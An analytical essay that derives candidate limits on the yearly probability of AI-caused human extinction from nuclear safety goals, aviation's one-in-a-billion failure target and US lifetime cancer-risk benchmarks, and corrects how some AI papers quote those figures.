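Travers describes the safety goals as "not limits, but something to strive to attain". In 1990 the Commission told its staff not to use them in decisions on particular licences. In 1998 the advisory committee suggested adding an upper limit, above which a plant would have to act at once. Travers recommended against changing the policy, because existing rules already required improvements wherever a plant needed them for "adequate protection". Adequate protection is the legal standard for American reactors, and the Commission has never attached a probability to it. American regulators therefore do not automatically close a reactor whose risk to a neighbour exceeds 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>.

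The goals also have a narrower scope than p, which includes deliberate misuse. In 1983 the Commission left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of the goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks, and said it would do everything necessary to keep them very low. A limit derived from the goals could also leave out misuse, but it would then cover only accidents and loss of control.

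The health objectives apply to each plant site and the supporting targets to each reactor, so the total risk that the goals tolerate grows as a country builds more plants and reactors. A person usually lives near one nuclear plant at most, but everyone is exposed to the risk from every AI developer. It therefore matters a great deal whether each developer is allowed a risk of 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> or all developers share that limit.

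### A share of the background risk of extinction

The 0.1% rule can also be applied as a ratio. The Commission compared prompt deaths with other prompt deaths and cancers with other cancers. Someone who regards extinction as a separate kind of harm could likewise limit the risk of extinction from AI to 0.1% of the risk from other causes.

That requires an estimate of the background risk. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall published an upper bound on the natural part of it in 2019, in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. Their method uses the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years:

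1. Suppose that natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions, had a one-in-14,000 chance of ending humanity each year.
2. The chance of surviving 200,000 such years in a row would be (1 − 1/14,000)<sup>200,000</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>−7</sup>.
3. Humanity would have needed luck of less than one in a million to be here. The true yearly risk is therefore almost certainly below one in 14,000.

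The AI limit is then at most 0.1% of 1/14,000, or 7 × 10<sup>−8</sup> a year. This is about seven times stricter than the accident objective and corresponds to roughly 590 expected deaths a year.

One in 14,000 a year is an upper bound on the natural extinction risk, and the real figure may be far lower. At one in 87,000 a year, humanity would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the true rate is probably below that too. Using one in 87,000 lowers the AI limit to 1.1 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. They also consider the longer survival of the genus *Homo*, which suggests a natural risk below one in 870,000 and an AI limit of about 10<sup>−9</sup>.

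Our survival so far may be weaker evidence for the bound than it seems, because nobody could ever observe their own species to be extinct. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that this was unlikely to affect the bounds. They add that the bounds fit what is known about how long other mammals and early human species lasted, which doesn't depend on our own survival.

Deciding what belongs in the background is harder. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cover only natural causes and say that their method offers no guarantee about dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war. But the Commission's accident objective uses all other accidents as its background, and most fatal accidents in America involve cars, drugs or falls. Applying the same rule to extinction would therefore mean including human-made risks. If nuclear war and engineered pandemics together brought the background to, say,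 one in 1,000 a year, the rule would allow AI a risk of 10<sup>−6</sup> a year.

The overdose problem is worse in that version, because careless handling of dangerous viruses would raise the background risk and so allow AI developers to impose more risk. The natural rate is safer to use because no one can raise it. It also has a precedent in nuclear safety. In 1981 Chauncey Starr proposed a design target of 10<sup>−8</sup> a year for a person's risk from a nuclear plant, which Starr put at about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone.

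Starr, though, used a share of 1%, and 1% of the natural extinction bound is 7 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Mitra and colleagues took 1% of the yearly death rate of ten-year-old white girls, the lowest of any group, and got 10<sup>−6</sup>. Another proposal allowed a plant to add as much risk as the natural variation in background radiation across the country, which came to 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. Solomon and Nelson compared about 90 such criteria and found that they often differed by orders of magnitude, though the grounds for them were equally plausible.

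The share-of-background method leaves both the share and the background risk to be chosen. An advantage of 7 × 10<sup>−8</sup> is that it takes the share from an adopted policy and the background from evidence. It still depends on the judgement that the share of background risk considered acceptable for people living near a reactor is also acceptable for a risk of human extinction.

### The 1980 proposal

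The Commission could have capped total deaths as well. In October 1980 its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards sent it a trial set of goals that did so. Each had a goal level and a higher level above which the risk would be unacceptable. Solomon and Nelson list the committee's caps on deaths for every 10<sup>10</sup> kilowatt-hours of electricity:

| Deaths per 10<sup>10</sup> kilowatt-hours | Goal | Upper limit |
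|---|---|---|
| Delayed deaths, from cancer | 2 | 10 |
| Early deaths, weighted by size of accident | 0.4 | 2 |

The committee based these numbers on a comparison with coal. Pollution from a coal-fired plant producing that much electricity would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people. The committee took the low estimate of 10 as the upper limit for cancer deaths from a nuclear plant and set the goal at a fifth of that. For early deaths, it divided both the limit and the goal by five.

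The weighting is the 1.2 discussed earlier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history calls it a "risk aversion coefficient", which could mean that each early death counts 1.2 times or that the number of deaths is raised to the power of 1.2. Only the second reading fits the committee's aim of giving extra weight to the largest accidents. If each death counted 1.2 times, 1,000 deaths would count as 1,200 whether they happened together or one at a time.

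A large reactor with an output of one gigawatt produces about 0.874 × 10<sup>10</sup> kilowatt-hours in a year. Giving all the world's AI the allowance of one such reactor, the calculation for early deaths is:

1. The goal allows 0.4 × 0.874 = 0.35 weighted deaths a year, and the upper limit allows 1.75.
2. An extinction counts as (8.3 × 10<sup>9</sup>)<sup>1.2</sup> = 8.0 × 10<sup>11</sup> weighted deaths.
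3. Dividing gives p = 4.4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> for the goal and 2.2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> for the upper limit.

The exponent makes the limit about 100 times stricter. Without it, the results would be 4.2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> and 2.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Limiting one person's risk instead of total deaths changes the result far more. The same proposal set a goal of 10<sup>−6</sup> a year for the early-death risk of the person most exposed at a site. Using that goal as p gives a limit over two million times looser than 4.4 × 10<sup>−13</sup>.

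In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a nuclear industry trade body, proposed a goal of less than 0.1 deaths a year for every 1,000 megawatts, about the capacity of one large reactor. The proposal had no exponent. If the goal is read as a cap on total deaths from AI, dividing 0.1 by the world population of 8.3 billion gives a maximum extinction probability of 1.2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> a year, so even the industry's own figure produces a very strict limit.

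Solomon and Nelson opposed giving large accidents extra weight. They argued that a large accident seems worse than its death toll only because it also causes indirect harm, such as the risks of evacuation and clean-up. An analyst who counts those harms properly and then adds extra weight counts them twice. The same objection applies to anyone who follows Kent in dividing by ten million for people not yet born, then uses an exponent of 1.2 because extinction is worse than its death toll. If extinction is worse because of the lost future, dividing by ten million already accounts for that.

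### What the recent reforms changed

The safety goals nearly became binding for new kinds of reactor. In 2019 Congress told the Commission to write licensing rules that would work for any reactor technology, and from 2020 the staff drafted rules that required applicants to show that their plants met the two health objectives. The commissioners rejected that requirement after receiving the draft in 2023 (White, 2024, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*). They told the staff to let each applicant propose and justify a measure of the plant's overall risk, which could be the health objectives, the core damage frequency or something new.

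Critics objected that the staff's version would in effect force every applicant to produce a detailed probabilistic risk assessment, even where another method could show that the plant was safe. White, whose organisation promotes advanced reactors, shared this objection. But a rule that lets applicants choose the measure is less useful for deriving an AI limit, because it no longer provides a single number to copy. Such a rule resembles the European Code of Practice for AI, under which companies choose their own thresholds.

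In May 2025 President Trump ordered a broader reform, giving the Nuclear Regulatory Commission 18 months to rewrite its regulations. He also told it to reconsider the duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, and the assumption that even the smallest dose adds a proportionate risk of cancer. Changing that assumption would make the cancer objective easier to meet, because analysts would expect fewer cancers from a given release. The objective itself would not change, because 0.1% of the cancer death rate does not depend on how analysts estimate the effects of radiation. The Commission's history, published three months after the order, still describes the 1986 goals as the policy that guides its decisions on extra safety measures.

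For AI, losing the duty to reduce doses further would matter more. Anyone adapting nuclear rules who wants both that duty and an individual-risk limit may do better with the British rules.

### Britain's targets

The *Safety Assessment Principles* of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation give two figures for each numerical target. New plants should at least meet the looser one, the "basic safety level". Once a plant meets the stricter one, the "basic safety objective", inspectors need not press for further improvements, but the operator must still make any that are reasonably practicable.

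For one person outside the site, the level is 10<sup>−4</sup> a year and the objective is 10<sup>−6</sup>. The principles also have a target for societal risk, which the American policy lacks. For accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people, whether immediately or later, the level is 10<sup>−5</sup> a year and the objective is 10<sup>−7</sup>. The table applies all three readings to these four figures, assuming for the last reading that the accident kills exactly 100 people.

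| Reading | p from the basic safety level | p from the basic safety objective |
|---|---|---|
| Individual-risk | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| Event-frequency | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Expected-deaths | 1.2 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> |

The British regulator's document can therefore support a tolerable probability of extinction anywhere from one in 10,000 to about one in 10<sup>15</sup> a year, which differ by a factor of about 80 billion. Choosing the objective instead of the level lowers the limit by a factor of 100. Reading the targets as a cap on expected deaths, instead of a limit on each person's risk, lowers it by a further factor of about 800 million.

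The top of that range is the easiest to rule out. The societal target covers any accident that kills 100 or more people, so it already covers extinction. It limits the combined probability of all such accidents at a site to 10<sup>−5</sup> a year, and extinction could only be a small part of that total. A regulator who accepts the societal target can't consistently accept extinction at 10<sup>−4</sup>, even though the individual target alone would permit it.

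The bottom of the range is less firm because the societal target covers all accidents that kill 100 people or more. If those accidents killed 10,000 people on average, the expected-deaths results would be 100 times looser, at 1.2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> and 1.2 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. The target doesn't set separate limits for accidents that kill 1,000 or a million people, so anyone applying it to AI has to decide how much rarer those accidents should be.

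## Derive a limit from aviation's one-in-a-billion target

Aviation's best-known figure, one in a billion, applies to one kind of failure in one aircraft during one hour of flight, whereas the nuclear goals apply to a whole plant or reactor over a year. To apply the aviation figure to AI, an analyst has to convert hours into years and decide whether extinction corresponds to one of those failures or to all of them together. The resulting limits range from about one in 1,100 to one in six trillion a year.

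### What the target covers

Before an airline may fly a new type of airliner, the manufacturer must show regulators that the design is safe. Its engineers list the "failure conditions" of the aircraft's systems, such as a loss of all electrical power or a rudder that moves by itself, and work out how each would affect the people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classes a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

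The current American rule, in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires that each catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets the same two requirements for "any" such condition in CS 25.1309, which appears alongside *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* in its design standards.

Neither rule gives a number for "extremely improbable". The American rule defines an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody expects to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of a given type. The number comes from the FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which translates the phrase into an average probability "on the order of" 10<sup>−9</sup> or less per flight-hour. This guidance replaced a 1988 version, which papers on AI cite, but kept the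 same figure. The guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer may propose another way to show that a design complies.

Engineers calculate the average by dividing the number of times they predict the failure will happen to all aircraft of the type by the hours those aircraft will fly. If 5,000 aircraft fly 60,000 hours each, they fly 300 million hours in total. A failure condition at exactly 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour would then be expected to occur 0.3 times in the life of the fleet, which roughly fits the definition in words.

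The target is the last step of a scale on which worse failures must be rarer:

| Failure condition | Example of its effect | Highest probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Physical distress to passengers, possibly injuries | 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 10<sup>−9</sup> |

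The limit is "on the order of" 10<sup>−9</sup>, so it is not an exact cutoff. The FAA says it could accept a calculated probability three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, so 3 × 10<sup>−9</sup> may be acceptable for a catastrophic condition.

The scale covers accidental equipment failures. Separate rules cover airframe strength and engine rotor bursts. The FAA's definition of an external event excludes sabotage, and the agency does not think it feasible to put probabilities on pilots' mistakes. Like the American nuclear goals, the target therefore covers fewer causes than p does.

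### Where one in a billion comes from

The number goes back to the supersonic airliner Concorde. According to the FAA's history of it, the British Civil Aviation Authority reasoned in the 1960s as follows:

1. A severe accident happened about once in a million flight-hours, a rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> per hour.
2. Roughly 10% of those accidents resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems. All systems together should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours, or 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour.
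3. To check that total, engineers would have to analyse every hazard in the aircraft together, which the authority found onerous and somewhat impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10<sup>−7</sup> / 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup>.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. The one-in-a-billion target combines a rough accident rate for 1960s aircraft, a rough estimate of the share of accidents caused by aircraft systems, and an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft, a round number that kept the paperwork manageable. If a modern aircraft had 300 such conditions and each just met the target, its systems could cause an accident three times as often as the British authority intended.

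The rate in step 1, 10<sup>−6</sup> per hour, is how often accidents happened, and the authority did not propose it as a tolerable rate. Converting it into a yearly limit for AI would set that limit at the accident rate of early jet travel. The lower figures aren't tolerated accident rates either. The FAA says that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". It has kept them because aircraft designed using them and the other requirements have proved acceptably safe in service.

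### The ban on single failures

Those other requirements matter as much as the one-in-a-billion target. The FAA tells manufacturers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to design the aircraft to survive it. Failures with a common cause count as a single failure, so a second fuel pump isn't a backup if the same dirty fuel would clog both.

Since 2024 the American rule has also limited hidden failures, which nobody notices when they happen. Suppose a main pump fails once in 100 million hours, and there is a one-in-ten chance at any moment that its backup has already broken unnoticed. The chance of losing both is 10<sup>−8</sup> × 0.1 = 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour, which meets the target. But on one flight in ten, only the main pump prevents a catastrophe. The revised rule excludes this design because it limits the probability of the hidden failure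 to one in 1,000 when two failures together would be catastrophic.

Applying only the number to AI would omit these requirements. Under the full rule, a developer who relied on one safeguard, such as a single program that watches a model for dangerous behaviour, would not comply even with a calculated failure rate of one in a billion. Two such programs built from the same model might also count as one safeguard, since both could miss the same dangerous behaviour.

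### From flight-hours to a year

AI systems run day and night, so the simplest conversion treats all the world's AI as one aircraft that never lands.

1. A year has 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours.
2. One failure condition at 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour has a yearly probability of 8.8 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, about one in 114,000.
3. The assumed 100 failure conditions together have a yearly probability of 8.8 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, about one in 1,100.
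4. If the aircraft carries 150 people, the expected-deaths reading multiplies the result of step 2 by 150 and divides it by 8.3 billion. That gives 1.6 × 10<sup>−13</sup>.

The figure of 8.8 × 10<sup>−6</sup> comes from treating extinction as one failure condition among several. It suits an analyst who is setting a limit for one route to extinction, such as AI that helps terrorists build a pathogen, and separate limits for the other routes. Using it as the value of p would be stricter than the aviation precedent, because p covers every route.

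Restoring the 100 conditions fixes that mismatch, because p counts extinction by any route, just as passengers care about a crash whichever system causes it. But the resulting limit of 8.8 × 10<sup>−4</sup> is almost nine times looser than even the British nuclear limit of 10<sup>−4</sup>. It would allow an 8% chance of extinction over a century and an expected 7.3 million deaths a year. That is hard to reconcile with a rule under which nobody should expect a catastrophe in the whole life of a fleet.

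Both figures use the event-frequency reading. The individual-risk reading gives the same results for a passenger who never leaves the aircraft, if every catastrophe kills everyone on board. This is a fair way to think about AI, because people can't step off the planet to avoid it. Real passengers and crew do get off, however. A pilot who flies 900 hours a year would face a risk of 9 × 10<sup>−5</sup> from all systems at the design target, and 9 × 10<sup>−7</sup> from any one failure condition. If regulators find the hourly target acceptable partly because nobody spends a whole year in the air, the pilot's figures are the better ones to borrow. (An analyst who added up the hours of every AI user would get a far larger multiplier than 8,760.)

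The expected-deaths result is 55 million times stricter than the step 2 result, because the world's population of 8.3 billion is 55 million times the 150 people on an airliner. This approach assumes that regulators accept the loss of an airliner at this rate only because an airliner holds so few people. The same calculation for all 100 conditions gives 1.6 × 10<sup>−11</sup>.

### How many deaths the target allows for

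The 150 is a round figure for the people aboard a medium-sized airliner, and the rules contain no such number. A failure that would kill two people and a failure that would kill 500 are both catastrophic, with the same target. EASA also plans to apply 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. The expected-deaths reading therefore gives a different p for each size of aircraft:

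| People killed | Example | Resulting p per year, one failure condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fewest deaths that count as catastrophic | 2.1 × 10<sup>−15</sup> |
| 5 | Air taxi | 5.3 × 10<sup>−15</sup> |
| 150 | Medium-sized airliner | 1.6 × 10<sup>−13</sup> |
| 500 | Very large airliner | 5.3 × 10<sup>−13</sup> |

Aviation regulators don't set a stricter target for a 500-seat aircraft than for an air taxi, as they would if they wanted to cap expected deaths. This is evidence that the target is meant to limit how often catastrophic failures happen, regardless of how many people each one kills.

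The step from hazardous to catastrophic is evidence against it. A failure that kills one passenger can count as hazardous, and may then happen 100 times as often as one that destroys the aircraft. (The FAA refused a request from Canada's regulator to class any death as catastrophic, partly because the change would depart from long-standing practice.) The limit for a failure that kills one person allows 10<sup>−7</sup> × 1 = 10<sup>−7</sup> expected deaths per hour, and the limit for the loss of an airliner with 150 people allows 10<sup>−9</sup> × 150 = 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. These are nearly equal, as they would be on an F-N line with a slope of −1.

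Aviation regulators require deadlier failures to be rarer, but their scale treats all failures that kill two or more people alike. This matters little for aircraft, which carry several hundred people at most, but it gives no guidance on an event that kills billions. The event-frequency results are therefore again only upper limits.

### The safety that airlines achieve

Engineers mostly use calculations to show that a design meets the target, whereas accident statistics cover real flights and accidents from all causes. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal. If an average flight lasts two hours, that is about one fatal accident per ten million flight-hours, or 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour.

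The British authority allowed that rate for accidents caused by aircraft systems alone, whereas the 2025 rate covers all causes, including pilot error and weather. If systems still cause a tenth of accidents, they cause about one per 100 million flight hours, a tenth of the rate allowed. The one-tenth share is decades old and the flight length is an assumption, so this comparison is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

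For a traveller, the most useful statistic is what IATA calls fatality risk. It weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, so a crash that kills half of them counts as half an accident. In IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), the average for 2021 to 2025 is 0.12 per million flights. Someone who boards a randomly chosen flight therefore has a 1.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> chance of being killed on it. Multiplying by the number of flights gives the traveller's yearly risk, which the individual-risk reading uses as p:

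| Airlines used | Occasional flyer, 2 flights a year | Frequent flyer, 100 flights a year |
|---|---|---|
| World average | 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| IATA members | 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| African operators | 3.7 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |

"As safe as flying" can thus mean anything from 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> to 1.8 × 10<sup>−4</sup> a year, a factor of about 3,000. An analyst who uses the phrase for AI needs to say how often the person flies and with whom. A single year's statistics are also a poor basis because a few crashes dominate them. Fatality risk was 0.03 per million flights in 2023 and 0.17 in 2025, when two accidents caused more than half of the deaths. The five-year and ten-year averages are both 0.12.

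The world-average result for an occasional flyer is about half the American nuclear objective for accidents, which is 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. The result for a frequent flyer is 24 times that objective. People run these risks, but no authority has declared them acceptable. Travellers also choose to fly and benefit from it, while nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction.

People killed by aircraft they weren't flying in are a closer match. In 2025, airline accidents killed 394 people on board and 35 others. Dividing 35 by the world population gives a yearly risk of 4 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, about one-sixtieth of the occasional flyer's. This probably overstates an ordinary bystander's risk, because IATA's category for deaths outside the aircraft includes ground workers and people in other aircraft, and 2025 had the most deaths in seven years.

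The expected-deaths reading can also be applied to aviation's actual safety record. Accidents killed an average of 198 people a year on board aircraft between 2021 and 2025, and dividing that by the world's population of 8.3 billion gives 2.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. This is 150,000 times looser than the 1.6 × 10<sup>−13</sup> from the design target, because it counts every flight in the world instead of one fault in one aircraft. The world total is the better match in scope, since p covers all AI worldwide. However, 198 deaths a year is the industry's past record, and regulators don't treat it as an allowance.

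### How AI papers quote the target

Koessler and colleagues, citing the 1988 circular, give the target as at most 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight-hour for failures that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. The unit is right, but they omit the word "each", so a reader can't tell whether the figure applies to each failure condition separately or to all of them combined. Their description of the failures is also out of date, because the American rule has defined a catastrophe by multiple deaths since 2024, and the phrase about safe flight and landing now appears only in a note in the guidance.

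The OECD's account of the meeting at the AI Action Summit takes the figure from Koessler and colleagues and keeps the unit "per flight-hour". It misprints the number as "1 x 109" instead of 1 x 10⁻⁹, but the words "one in a billion" are correct.

Campos and colleagues make a larger mistake by describing the target as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, which they convert to one in 114,155 plane-years. The division is right for an aircraft that flies continuously (10<sup>9</sup> / 8,760), but the target applies to one failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. With 100 conditions, system failures alone could destroy an aircraft once in about 1,140 plane-years. If 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour were the limit for a whole aircraft, the world's airlines would be exceeding it by a factor of 100, since recent statistics give a fatal accident rate of 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour.

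Campos and colleagues use the figure to show that a regulator, not the companies, sets the tolerance in aviation, and the correction doesn't affect that argument. But an AI limit derived from the uncorrected figure would be 100 times stricter than the precedent supports.

Dropping "per flight-hour" causes a larger error. None of these three sources does so, but "one in a billion" sounds complete without a unit, and someone who compares it with a yearly probability of extinction has mistaken an hourly rate for a yearly one. A limit of 10<sup>−9</sup> a year is 8,760 times stricter than one of 10<sup>−9</sup> an hour. Combined with the whole-aircraft error, this makes the limit 876,000 times stricter, at 10<sup>−9</sup> a year instead of 8.8 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. There may be good reasons to limit the probability of extinction to one in a billion a year, but the aviation target does not provide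 them.

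## Derive a limit from lifetime cancer benchmarks

American regulators of cancer-causing substances measure risk over a lifetime, not per year or per flight-hour. Their two best-known benchmarks are a one-in-a-million (10<sup>−6</sup>) and a one-in-10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>) chance of getting cancer. Applied to extinction and spread over 70 years, these give yearly probabilities of 1.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> and 1.4 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. But regulators accept less risk to each person when they expect more cases in total, which makes the limit for extinction stricter.

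### How one in 100 million became one in a million

The one-in-a-million benchmark started with the regulation of drug residues in meat. American law bars food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. In 1962 Congress made an exception for livestock drugs, provided that inspectors using an approved test could find no residue in the meat, milk or eggs. Chemists then learned to detect ever smaller traces, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide how sensitive an approved test must be.

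The FDA took its first risk figure from Mantel and Bryan (1961), who proposed in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* a way to estimate the risk from a tiny dose using animal experiments at large doses. They defined "virtual safety" as a risk of one in 100 million and called the definition arbitrary. In its proposal in the *Federal Register* (1973), the FDA gave the same figure as an example and described the resulting exposure level as "arbitrary but conservative".

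In 1977 the FDA raised the figure from one in 100 million to one in a million. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a compilation named after the livestock hormone DES, quotes the agency's reasons. The FDA considered the earlier figure "unduly limiting" and thought it did little extra for public health. It wanted the acceptable risk to be as high as possible without significantly increasing human cancer, so that farmers could use the drugs. Outside suggestions ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100 million. The agency found it hard to choose between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and took the more cautious figure.

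A federal court set the 1977 rule aside because manufacturers had not had a proper chance to comment on its scientific basis, according to *Regulating Carcinogens in Food* (Merrill, 1978), written by a former chief counsel of the FDA. The agency proposed the same figure again in 1979 and made it final in 1987, according to FDA's *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"*. *FDA "Sensitivity of the Method" final rule* quotes the 1987 text as saying there was a "clear consensus" that risks of about one in a million were insignificant. There was less agreement about higher risks, and some commenters thought that one in 10,000 might be insignificant too. There was therefore no consensus that every risk above one in a million is too high.

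### The benzene decisions

Benzene, a solvent and a component of petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the permitted concentration in air from ten parts per million to one. It reasoned that no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe, so exposure should be as low as feasible. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new standard because OSHA had not first found that the existing exposure posed a "significant" risk.

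The lead opinion gave two examples. If the odds are one in a billion that a person will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly not significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene in it kills one person in a thousand, a reasonable person "might well consider the risk significant" and act to reduce it. The justices added that the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket" and left OSHA to decide where the boundary lay. One in a thousand is therefore an example of a risk that may be too high, and an analyst who uses it as a tolerable level for AI misreads the opinion.

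The justices did not classify another risk in the case as either significant or insignificant. An industry witness had estimated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is a yearly risk of 1.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup> for each worker, or about one in 2,000 over a 45-year career. The justices objected that OSHA had never found that preventing those deaths would be a significant gain.

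The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates the benzene that escapes from factories into the air outside. In 1987 an appeals court told it to set such standards in two steps, and EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) put numbers on them:

1. The agency decides what risk is acceptable, looking only at health. It presumes that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 10<sup>−4</sup> is acceptable for the person exposed to the highest concentration.
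2. It then sets the legal standard with "an ample margin of safety", and may now consider cost and feasibility. It tries to bring as many people as possible below a lifetime risk of about 10<sup>−6</sup>.

So 10<sup>−4</sup> is a flexible limit and 10<sup>−6</sup> is a goal. The EPA said that 10<sup>−4</sup> was not "a rigid line", and that it might find a lower risk unacceptable if other health evidence was bad enough. The decisions it announced with the policy kept the lifetime cancer risk at or below about one in a million for more than 99% of the people living within 50 kilometres of the benzene sources.

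### From a lifetime to a year

For small risks, the yearly figure is the lifetime figure divided by the number of years. The EPA assumes 70 years of exposure. The Supreme Court gave no period for its petrol example, but the law in question protects employees over a whole working life, for which 45 years is a reasonable assumption. The individual-risk reading uses the results as p:

| Benchmark | Period | Resulting p per year | Expected deaths per year |
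|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−3</sup>, Supreme Court's example | 45 years | 2.2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 184,000 |
| 10<sup>−4</sup>, EPA's presumptive limit | 70 years | 1.4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 11,900 |
| 10<sup>−6</sup>, EPA's goal and FDA's level | 70 years | 1.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 119 |
| 10<sup>−8</sup>, FDA's 1973 example | 70 years | 1.4 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 1.2 |

The benchmarks apply to cancer cases, not all of which are fatal. If half were fatal, a limit on deaths would be half as high, which is too small a change to matter here.

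Mixing up the periods matters much more. When the FDA defended one in a million in 1977, it noted that the average American's risk of dying in a road accident was about one in 4,000 per year. The FDA's figure covers a lifetime, and 70 years at the road accident rate adds up to about one in 57, so the road risk is 17,500 times larger, rather than the 250 times found by comparing the two figures directly. The Supreme Court's one-in-a-billion example understates the lifetime risk because it applies to a single drink. Someone who takes five such drinks a day for 70 years runs a total risk of 1.3 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, slightly more than the EPA's presumptive limit.

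Dividing by 70 also assumes that the risk is the same every year. Some people expect the risk from AI to be concentrated in the few years when developers first build systems more capable than people. If all of it falls within one decade, a lifetime budget of 10<sup>−6</sup> allows 10<sup>−7</sup> a year for those ten years, seven times the figure in the table. The 10<sup>−4</sup> budget allows 10<sup>−5</sup> a year.

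The FDA made a similar adjustment in its 1973 proposal. If a disease affects at most 10% of animals, no more than 10% of the meat comes from animals treated for it. The agency could therefore allow a risk of one in ten million for someone who ate treated meat every day, and the actual consumer's risk would still be one in 100 million.

That adjustment works because something limits the exposure. For AI, the analyst has to show that the risk will nearly disappear after the decade. If it continued at 10<sup>−7</sup> a year for 70 years, the total would be 7 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, or seven times the budget. Without good evidence that the risk will end, 1.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> a year is the safer figure.

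### What changes when the harm is extinction

Cancers from pollution occur independently of one another, so if everyone alive had a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, there would almost certainly be between 8,000 and 8,600 cases, whereas an extinction would either kill everyone or not happen.

Scattered harm also lets regulators correct a mistake. Much of the evidence against benzene came from workers who had already died. One study that OSHA considered found seven leukaemia deaths among 748 workers, when about 1.4 would have been expected. A regulator who sets a cancer limit too high can count the extra cases and lower the limit, but nobody could revise a limit on extinction risk after an extinction.

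A cancer limit is also stricter than it looks, because regulators compare it with a deliberately high estimate of the risk. The EPA calculates the risk to someone who breathes the highest predicted concentration 24 hours a day for 70 years. The FDA assumed that a person eats the maximum residue every day for life and that meat products make up a third of their diet. According to Merrill, the agency believed the most likely risk was several orders of magnitude below one in a million. Anyone who applies the limit of 1.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> to AI should therefore compare it with a deliberately high estimate of the risk from AI. If a regulator's estimates are typically 100 times too high, the equivalent limit for a best guess is 1.4 × 10<sup>−10</sup>.

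The EPA can accept a lifetime risk of 10<sup>−4</sup> for the most exposed person because hardly anyone else faces a risk that high. Extinction would put everyone at the same risk, so a lifetime risk of 10<sup>−4</sup> from AI would meet the limit in the EPA's first step but leave nobody below 10<sup>−6</sup>, the goal of its second step. 1.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> is therefore a better translation of the EPA's policy than 1.4 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, although it treats a goal as a limit.

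The number of people exposed influenced the EPA's decisions. At plants that made ethylbenzene and styrene, the EPA left in place a lifetime cancer risk of 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> for the most exposed person. It expected these plants to cause about one cancer nationwide every 300 years, and further controls would have cost some $200,000 a year to cut emissions by less than 1%. If everyone on Earth faced that risk, there would be about 2,400 cases a year.

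### What agencies did in 132 decisions

Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, looked for patterns like this in 132 decisions by American federal agencies. For each decision they collected whatever estimates officials had at the time: the lifetime risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed and the expected cancer deaths per year. They drew two lines, an upper one above which agencies always acted and a lower one below which they never did.

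| Size of the total harm | Lifetime risk above which agencies always acted | Lifetime risk below which they never acted |
|---|---|---|
| Few expected deaths | about 4 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| Largest, with the whole US population exposed | about 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> |

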